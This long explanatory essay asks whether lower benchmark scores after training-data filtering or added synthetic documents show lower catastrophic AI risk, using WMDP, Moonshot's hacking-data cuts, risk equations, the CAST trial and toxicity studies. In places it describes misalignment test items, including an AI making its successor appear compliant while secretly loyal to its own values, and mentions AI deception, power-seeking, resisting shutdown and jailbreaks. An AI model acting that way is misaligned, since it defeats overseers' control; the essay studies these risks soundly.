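# Do lower benchmark scores show that training-data interventions reduce catastrophic AI risk?

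## Data interventions and the scores used to judge them

A data intervention is a deliberate change to a language model's training text that a developer hopes will make the model safer. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a training set. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the method "effectively improves model safety".

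The experiment shows only that a model trained without the text picks the right answer about three percentage points less often than a model trained with it, on a test where random guessing gives 25%. Most readers will take "safety" to mean that a catastrophe has become less likely, which is a much bigger claim. Supporting it takes several more steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

Companies now apply similar reasoning to commercial releases. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks,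 and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The gap between 90.5% and 81% isolates the effect of the change in data, but someone worried about hackers will care more about the released model's 81%, which is still more than twice Kimi K3's score.

### How developers train a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and training adjusts the model when its predictions are wrong. Most of this happens in pretraining, on general text that comes largely from the web. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage that follows, on selected, better text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and judgments about which of two answers is better. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment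 Pretraining*, trained fairly small models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, and then about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

Leading developers' models are orders of magnitude larger, and their post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for solving tasks. These tasks count as data too. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not intended to teach its model to hack. The company traced the ability to security content scattered through the general midtraining text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix, and cut both.

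Most safety work has traditionally taken place during post-training, when developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the usual argument for intervening during pretraining instead. Later training rarely removes an ability the model gained in pretraining, and a user can often recover it with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new text. A model that never learned the ability should be harder to exploit in this way.

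### What they change in the data

The simplest intervention removes whole documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology text that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological weapons. The filter first uses a keyword list to flag every document that contains at least two suspicious terms, roughly 8% of the pretraining set. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) then estimates how likely each flagged document is to be on the unwanted subject, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. A developer who wants a stricter and cruder filter can skip the classifier and remove every flagged document.

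Setting the threshold is a judgment call because a stricter setting removes more weapons text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Choosing the classifier is also difficult. The most accurate one that Chen and colleagues tried on labelled test documents was a large model that needed too much compute to run over the whole corpus. When they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the filter no longer lowered the weapons score. The researchers suspect that its accuracy on the test documents didn't carry over because those documents, which were synthetic, were too different from real training text.

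Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. A story about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence on food-borne disease, and models do learn from such fragments. The early model GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter single tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on context. In the milder version of the method, called loss masking, a flagged token stays in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict it. In the stronger version, a blank placeholder replaces the token. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge instead and checked that the models still knew biology.

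Other interventions add text to the training data. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many texts about scheming machines may behave like one when told that it is an AI. They used language models to write about 15 million documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. They then trained one model with documents showing good behaviour as about 1% of its training tokens, and another with about the same share of documents showing bad behaviour.

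A developer can also keep the bad text but alter or label it. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote their biology documents to contain false information, in subtle and blatant versions, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone. Labelling, or conditional training, puts a marker of quality or toxicity before the text so that the developer can later request good text from the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material, and a jailbreak may bring it out.

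Developers often report only that they filtered for harmful content, without specifying what that includes. The safety-filtering passage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, covers duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material, little of which relates to weapons. The report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

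### The appeal of low cost

Data interventions can require little computing compared with training itself. The classifier stage in *Deep Ignorance* used an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Adding documents requires no new algorithm or architecture. Tice and colleagues found that it lowered their models' scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on average across ordinary ability tests, and they argue that developers are likelier to adopt a safety technique when this "safety tax" is low. That seems right, and it is a serious point in favour of data interventions. A company that will spend almost nothing on safety might still filter its data with a keyword list, which may do more good than a better safeguard that it would never adopt.

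The tests are also cheap to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test in the Anthropic case, cost over $200,000 to build together with its datasets, but it is now public, a computer can mark it, and it works on a model that cannot yet hold a conversation. Studies with human participants are much slower and more expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both shared data filters and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's capabilities, among its priorities against weapons misuse. If cost guides their choices, developers will probably produce many filters with test scores and far fewer uplift studies.

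### Three kinds of score

To measure toxicity, a tester gives the model the openings of sentences, or sometimes whole requests, and lets it continue. A separate classifier rates each continuation for insults, threats and hatred. The toxicity score is either the average rating or the share of prompts that led to at least one continuation above a cut-off. It most directly measures abusive language, so a low score does not by itself show that the model is harmless in general.

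WMDP consists of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that relate to weapons without giving dangerous instructions. The score is the percentage of right answers. A cloze version leaves out the list of options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. The score is a proxy for how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. O'Brien and colleagues, who use the biology questions, describe them as a measure of factual knowledge, since real biological risk may require other abilities such as using tools.

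In a misalignment questionnaire, the model reads about a situation and chooses what an AI would do. In one of the 4,174 items that Tice and colleagues used, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or appear to comply while being secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The score is the share of bad choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt to reduce the effect of wording and option order. It represents the danger of AI systems that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown, but the model only picks options during the test.

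### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the probability and size of very large harms. One source is misuse, in which a person wants to do damage, such as a mass-casualty weapon attack, and the model supplies some of the ability. Another is misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something its developers and users do not want, which could lead to a loss of control over AI systems.

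Misuse depends mainly on what a model can do, while misalignment also depends on what it tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for changing tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts, but a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or overly compliant. If they are right, success at removing weapons knowledge gives little reason to expect that filtering will also reduce misalignment. However, Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI might deceive or sabotage its developers, which could leave a model both less able and less inclined to do so.

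### From a changed dataset to a changed risk

When people use one of these scores as evidence about catastrophe, it is a proxy benchmark, a substitute for something nobody can measure directly. How well it works as a substitute depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. For example, the theory part of a driving exam measures knowledge of the road rules quite well, but it is a poor measure of safe driving because a candidate can learn every sign and still brake too late.

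A test with this weakness can still be useful. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra too, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs stronger evidence because it goes much further beyond what was tested. Medicine has the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure used in place of strokes. Salaudeen and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among its indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so a benchmark that misses the risk could give regulators "a false sense of security".

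For a data intervention, the leap from dataset to catastrophe breaks down into a chain:

1. The data changed. The intervention removed or added the text it was supposed to, without much collateral damage.
2. The score changed. The difference is bigger than noise and comes from matched models, which developers train alike except for the data.
3. The model's ability or disposition changed. It really knows less or is less inclined to misbehave, and has not just become worse at this type of question.
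4. The change survives use and attack. It holds up when users hand the model a search tool or a textbook, and when somebody pays to retrain it.
5. What people or agents achieve changed. Attackers get less far with the model's help, or AI agents do less damage in real work.
6. The risk changed. Very large harms are now less likely or less severe, given everything else that attackers and AI systems can draw on.

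A score bears directly only on the second step. Even a well-executed first step may not be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter correctly kept. Uncertainty also compounds across the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two steps are secure and that each of the remaining four has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it do. The whole chain then has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of holding. The effect can also shrink at every step.

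The last step depends on facts outside the model, such as which other models attackers can already get. By Moonshot's count, reported by Constantin, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. The drop from 90.5% to 81% made Kimi a slightly worse free hacking tool than that rival instead of a better one. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the test is any guide, attackers who already have the DeepSeek model gain little from Kimi's release, and the cuts may be an important reason why. If no such rival had been available, the same drop would still have left attackers with a powerful new tool.

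## What must hold before a lower score shows a lower risk

A score that predicts danger well across many models can still mislead when a developer tries to lower it. Suppose a researcher ranked fifty models by their scores on a weapons-knowledge test, and again by how much each would help an attacker. The two rankings would probably be similar, since a large, well-trained model answers factual questions better on almost every subject and is also better at planning and at working out why something failed. If a developer then filtered the training data of one of these models and its score fell, the new score would be a poor guide to how much that model would help an attacker. The rankings matched because factual knowledge and practical skill had grown together in those models, and the filter may have removed only the knowledge.

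The score can also fall for reasons even less related to danger. The removed documents might contain the answers to the test's questions but little else that an attacker needs. Or the developer might build twenty filters and keep the one with the lowest score, which favours filters that happen to lower scores on that particular test. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the same problem with rising scores, warning that a company that trains its model to do well on a flawed ability test may only be "teaching to the test".

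### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medicine has a well-documented case of this mistake. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters.

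The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The investigators first gave every patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for 1,498 patients in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm accounted for most of the difference (43 on a drug, 16 on placebo). The usual explanation is that drugs that suppress minor extra beats can also set off fatal rhythms, especially in a damaged heart.

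The main trial included only patients in whom a drug had already worked well on the surrogate. A more precise heart monitor or a larger drop in extra beats would therefore not have revealed the problem, which the investigators found only by counting deaths.

Two years before that report, the biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989) had set out in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* what a surrogate must do before it can replace the real outcome. In plain words, his criteria are:

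1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
4. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing whether the patient had the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The last of these matters most. It requires that P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. This means the whole effect of the treatment must pass through the surrogate. The CAST drugs fell far short of this requirement, since a patient with few extra heartbeats on a drug was in more danger than a patient with equally few on placebo.

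For a data intervention, the same requirement means that two models with the same score must be equally useful to an attacker, even if they got that score for different reasons. For example, a large model might score 35% on a weapons-knowledge test because its developer filtered the training data, while a small model scores 35% because it is weak at everything. An attacker would probably get further with the large model, because it can probably read a supplied textbook, use software and spot errors in a plan much better than the small one. So somebody who learned what scores mean from unfiltered models would probably underestimate how dangerous a filtered model is.

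Few surrogates in medicine fully satisfy Prentice's criteria. Showing that a treatment has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate takes a lot of data on the outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, proposed looking across many trials instead, to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. AI researchers could do something similar with ten or twenty different filters, but catastrophes are too rare to use as the outcome. They would need one they can measure, such as how far people get in human trials with each model.

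The comparison with CAST is limited because the heart drugs acted directly on the organ that failed, so they had an obvious way to do harm. It is harder to see how deleting documents about pathogens would make a model more useful to a bioterrorist. The more likely error is to expect a large benefit and get a small one. Filtering could still raise the overall risk by changing people's decisions, for example if a developer sees the lower score and publishes weights that it would otherwise have kept private.

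### A simple equation for misuse

How much a filter helps depends on several things that no test of the model can measure. For misuse, a rough equation is:

expected harm = attempts × average chance of success × harm per success

The average chance of success covers both people who rely on the filtered model and people who use something else. If N is the number of attempts, s the share of attempts that rely on the model, q the chance that those attempts succeed, p the chance that the others succeed, and H the harm per success, the equation becomes N × [(1 − s) × p + s × q] × H.

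As an invented example, suppose there are 100 attempts at some kind of attack, each with a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 2.0. Twenty of the attempts rely on a particular model. Its developer filters the training data, which halves the chance of success for those twenty to 1%. They now contribute 0.2 expected successes and the other eighty still contribute 1.6, so the total falls by 10%, to 1.8.

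But half of the twenty attackers might switch to an unfiltered model and regain their 2% chance of success. Ninety attempts would then contribute 1.8 expected successes and ten would contribute 0.1, which brings the total to 1.9 and the cut to 5%. If everyone starts with the same chance of success, the proportional cut is the share of attackers who relied on the model, times the share of those who stay with it, times the proportional fall in their chance of success (here, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05). A benchmark can help estimate at most the last of these factors, and only if the fall in the score resembles the fall in the chance of success.

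These numbers may understate the benefit of filtering. They give everyone the same initial chance of success, whereas the main worry about AI and weapons is that a model could turn people who would otherwise fail into capable attackers. Suppose that the twenty attempts with the model succeed 6% of the time and the other eighty only 1%. The expected number of successes is still 2.0, but 1.2 of them now come from the twenty attempts with the model. If filtering halves the chance of success for those twenty, the total falls to 1.4, a cut of 30%. The benefit therefore depends on the model's share of successful attacks, which could be much larger than its share of attempts. Filtering might also deter some people from trying at all.

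Differences in harm can have the opposite effect. In the example where everyone has a 2% chance of success, the twenty who rely on the model might be amateurs whose successful attacks each do one unit of damage, while the other eighty attempts come from organised groups whose successful attacks each do ten. Expected harm would then be 16.4 units, and halving the amateurs' chance of success would lower it to 16.2, or by about 1%. Catastrophic risk comes mostly from the worst few events, so a filter that stops many small attacks may barely reduce it.

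Removing hacking data could also make a model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. The score on an attack test doesn't measure this loss either. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. In the original example, if better audits lowered the chance of success for all 100 attempts from 2% to 1.8%, they would prevent as many successful attacks as halving the chance for 20 of them.

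For misalignment, the number of attempts becomes the number of occasions on which an AI system could do serious damage, and the chance of success becomes the chance that the system tries and nobody stops it. Switching still matters, because customers may buy a rival's model if they find a more safely trained one less useful.

### How easily attackers can switch

Hackers have other models to choose from, some of them cheap. The testing company Vals tested models on multi-stage attacks against simulated corporate networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average over two tests. The best result was 81%, from Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced model for such work, which only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 in usage fees with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to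 $46 with another OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol.

If those results carry over to real networks, a developer who filters hacking data out of one open model should expect many would-be attackers to use other models instead. Restrictions on closed models would face the same problem, and Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks they may work less well than their developers had hoped. Switching may be less of a problem in biology, where the alternatives could be fewer or worse, but this can change within months as developers release new models.

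Switching models can also be expensive or risky for an attacker. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reported that the files took up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Either size is far beyond an ordinary home computer. An attacker who wants a private copy must rent or own powerful hardware, and one who uses a hosted copy leaves traces with the host. An attacker with few resources may therefore use whichever model is easiest to reach, even if a more capable one exists. The share of attackers who switch depends on their habits and budgets, and hardly anyone has measured it.

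### Lower than what?

The meaning of a lower score depends on which score it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example because Moonshot published figures for several comparisons.

Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A task counts as solved if the model takes control of the program within three attempts. The data cuts lowered the share of solved tasks from 90.5% to 81.0%, which doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%. These figures don't translate directly into real attacks. An attacker can try more than three times, which would probably narrow the gap between the models with and without the cuts.

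The number of tasks in the test matters too. On 100 tasks, a gap of 9.5 points would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points (treating the two sets of results as independent samples), so chance alone could almost explain it. On 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 3 points.

The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of additional post-training. That training raised the score by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have raised it by 57.2 without them, so the intervention removed about a sixth of the gain.

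The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, while leading US models scored 76.2%. A table that IT之家 published with the news of the weights gives K3.1 Pro 74.7% on the same benchmark. The set-ups may differ, so the exact size of the increase is not very reliable, but such a large rise is consistent with Moonshot's own finding that the new model is much stronger despite the cuts.

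The table also includes a third hacking test, ExploitGym, and scores for several rivals:

| Model | Moonshot's in-house test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | no score | no score |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no score | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no score | 100% | 42.4% |

The same released model solves 81% of the tasks on one test and 21% on another. Both a model's score and the measured effect of an intervention depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. If the cuts mainly hurt the model on the hardest problems, a test of mostly easier problems would show a small drop, and ExploitGym might show a large one. The figures that isolate the effect of the cuts come only from the in-house test, as does the DeepSeek score, which is the basis for thinking that Kimi is slightly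 weaker than DeepSeek.

Moonshot's own argument relies on a comparison with closed models. Maier reports that the company ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models that customers have been able to use for three months or longer. The public tests in the table support the claim that leading closed models are more capable. But a closed model's owner can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, while nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them. An open model with a lower score may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with a higher one.

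Judging the release itself requires comparing what happened after Moonshot published the weights with what would have happened if it had not. Whether the data cuts reduced risk depends on what Moonshot would have done without them. If it would have released the model anyway, the cuts probably helped a little. If it would have kept the weights private, the cuts made the release possible, and their effect includes adding a strong open model to those already available. In the invented example, twenty additional attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would cancel the whole benefit of the filter.

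Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. The claim that the cuts lowered the model's success rate on these tasks is about a criterion, and comparing models trained with and without the cuts can establish it if there are enough tasks. The claim that the cuts made the public safer is about a construct, and this comparison supplies only one of the several numbers required to support it.

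### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks provide even less of the information needed to estimate risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, using ideas from safety engineering, where risk combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a benchmark that ignores severity, a model that produces a hundred mild insults can score worse than one that produces a single usable plan for an attack.

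A pass/fail rate also says little about probability, since it depends on which prompts the test's designers chose. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. They suggest at least weighting the failure rate by how often people make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an early and small Claude model, using a collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate the shares. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content, which looks like a modest difference. Self-harm requests make up 0.05% of real queries and hateful ones 0.14%, so the formula gives about 1 failure in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. For sexual content, with a refusal rate of 84.8% and a share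 of 5.93%, it gives about 900 in 100,000. (The paper prints a much lower figure for that category, which does not follow from its own formula.)

This is an improvement for everyday harms, but it works poorly for catastrophic ones. Requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon are so rare that a sample of ordinary conversations may contain none. A person determined to get such help will also keep rephrasing after a refusal, so the response to a single request doesn't show whether they would eventually succeed. The formula still leaves out severity, which is most of what makes a risk catastrophic.

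Limited coverage is another weakness. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known problems with prompts fixed in advance, 33 are designed to find new versions of problems that researchers expect, and only two are designed to find unforeseen dangers. Only 72 include a statement of which risks they leave out. This matters especially for data interventions, because developers usually design the filter around the same known problems. If the filter and the test are based on the same list of dangers, a good score gives little information about dangers missing from that list.

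The difficulty extends beyond safety tests. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on language processing and machine learning. Many benchmarks were meant to measure broad, disputed qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but lacked settled definitions of them. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When a filter moves a score by three points, as in Anthropic's experiment, readers may not be able to tell without error bars whether the change is more than noise.

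The reviews show that the published score alone is rarely enough to tell whether a filter works, but they don't show that any particular filter fails. A test with loose definitions and no error bars may still detect a real change, especially a large one.

### When general ability moves the score

A safety score can also change because the model's general ability has changed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Some followed it very closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could raise its score on such a test just by training a larger model, and present the result as progress in safety. General ability mattered much less on other tests,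 including some that measure resistance to adversarial prompts.

The exact correlations come from 2024 models, but the check is still useful. On weapons-knowledge tests the relationship was reversed, and more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. A data filter that damages a model's general ability will therefore also lower its weapons score, and the developer may credit the filter with removing dangerous knowledge when it has only made the model worse overall.

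To rule out general damage, a developer can also compare matched models on ordinary tests. If the filtered model loses ten points on weapons questions and none on general science, the filter has probably removed weapons knowledge specifically, but a ten-point loss on both would not show that. Salaudeen and colleagues call this discriminant validity, the ability of a test to distinguish things that ought to be distinct. General damage looks unlikely in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A more exact check would compare its coding score with that of the version without the cuts.

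General ability seems to be part of the danger, since a model that reasons better is probably more useful to an attacker. This is a reason to keep weapons tests that track general ability when comparing one generation of models with the next. But a lower score on such a test isn't enough to show that a data filter is worth using. If the filter reduces the danger only by making the model less capable overall, the developer could have achieved the same reduction for less money by training a smaller model.

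### From scores to estimates of risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing terms of the risk equation by asking experts. The nonprofit SaferAI has done much of this work. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts information from Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a scenario of AI-assisted cybercrime. The aim is to use the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve to estimate how often an attacker with that model would succeed.

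Later that year, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack in a larger SaferAI project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model breaks an attack into steps and has terms much like those of the simple equation: how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage results. The inputs are scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Human experts estimated how a given score would change each term, using the Delphi method, in which people make separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which is much cheaper. A simulation then drew random values from all of the estimates thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

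This method is useful because it makes people write down assumptions that usually stay hidden. A reader who thinks most attackers would switch models can change that number and see how the estimate changes. But the experts have little to check their guesses against, since nobody has a record of how many real attacks followed from a given Cybench score. Agreement among simulated experts is even weaker evidence, because language models learn from much the same text and are likely to make the same mistakes. The mapping also stops working when models reach the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra already has 100% on ExploitBench, so a more dangerous successor would enter the calculation with the same score.

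Uncertainty in the separate terms also adds up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts multiply four independent factors to get a best guess of 2.0 successful attacks, and are 90% sure that their estimate of each factor is at most three times too high or too low. If the errors are symmetrical on a multiplicative scale, the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth of the best guess to nine times it, or about 0.2 to 18 successful attacks. A fall from 2.0 to 1.8 is far too small to notice within that range.

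It is easier to estimate only how much a filter changes the risk. The number of attempts and the harm per success are roughly the same with and without the filter, so they cancel out, leaving the three factors from the earlier example. If between 10% and 40% of attackers rely on the model, between 25% and 100% of those stay with it, and filtering cuts their chance of success by between 25% and 75%, then successful attacks fall by between 0.6% and 30%. To narrow this wide range, researchers would need to study attackers as well as improve tests of the model, because better tests can help only with the third factor.

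## Toxicity scores

Several research groups have compared the toxicity scores of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so there is good evidence about how filtering affects models' use of abusive language. It is much less clear that this evidence is relevant to catastrophic risk.

### How testers calculate the score

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that many later studies reused. The test uses 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, each cut in half. The model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. A classifier then rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The usual classifier is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had labelled, and defines a toxic comment as one that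 is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Testers usually summarise the ratings with two numbers:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 ratings for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations gets a rating of 0.5 or more.

In an invented example, a model writes five continuations for each of two prompts. The ratings are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60 for the first prompt, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for the second. The highest ratings are 0.60 and 0.40, so the expected maximum toxicity is the average of these, 0.50. One of the two prompts has a continuation above the cut-off, so the probability of toxicity is 50%, even though only one of the ten continuations is toxic. If a filter lowered the 0.60 to 0.45 and changed nothing else,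 the expected maximum toxicity would fall only to 0.425, but the probability of toxicity would fall to zero.

Both numbers are easy to misread. GPT-2's 48% probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts is the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of continuations that were toxic. A model would reach 48% if each continuation had only a 2.6% chance of being toxic, assuming that the attempts are independent and all prompts are equally risky.

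The ratings also don't measure how severe a text is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rating of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means only that Perspective's prediction is more certain. A mild but obvious insult can therefore get a higher rating than a veiled threat.

### What filtering does to abusive text

Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, and its probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Training it on documents labelled as toxic or non-toxic and then requesting non-toxic text lowered the probability only to 44%.

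Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, filtered the data before training instead. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web text called C4, and then trained three more after removing every document that Perspective rated above a threshold. The two right-hand columns give the probability of toxicity:

| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
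|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Rated above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Rated above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Rated above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The score falls with each stricter filter, which is strong evidence that the training text affects how abusive a model is. But the returns diminish quickly. The strictest filter removes more than half of the documents that the middle filter keeps, and it lowers the score on non-toxic prompts by only three more points.

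Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training documents and to score the results, so the models might have learned only to avoid whatever Perspective flags. To check this, they had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model or method. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic, and the average human and Perspective scores mostly rose and fell together.

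After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective had rated above 0.75 to be harmless. Many were false alarms triggered by words for minority groups. For the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations rated above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As abusive text becomes rarer, a larger share of a toxicity classifier's flags are wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive continuations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 continuations are abusive, it flags 80 of those and 18 harmless ones, so about a fifth of its flags are wrong. If filtering leaves only 10 abusive continuations out of 1,000, it flags 8 of those and about 20 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong. The filter in this example has cut abusive continuations by 90%, but a developer who keeps pushing the score down from there will mostly be removing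 harmless text.

### The costs that the score leaves out

A toxicity score does not measure how filtering affects the model's other performance. In the DeepMind study, the model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Prediction got worse for all groups of text, but more for text about women than about men, for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

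*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with other methods. It tested four ways of detoxifying a version of GPT-2. Only one was a data intervention, which trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The others changed how the model generates text or filtered its output. One of the methods that changed generation multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities.

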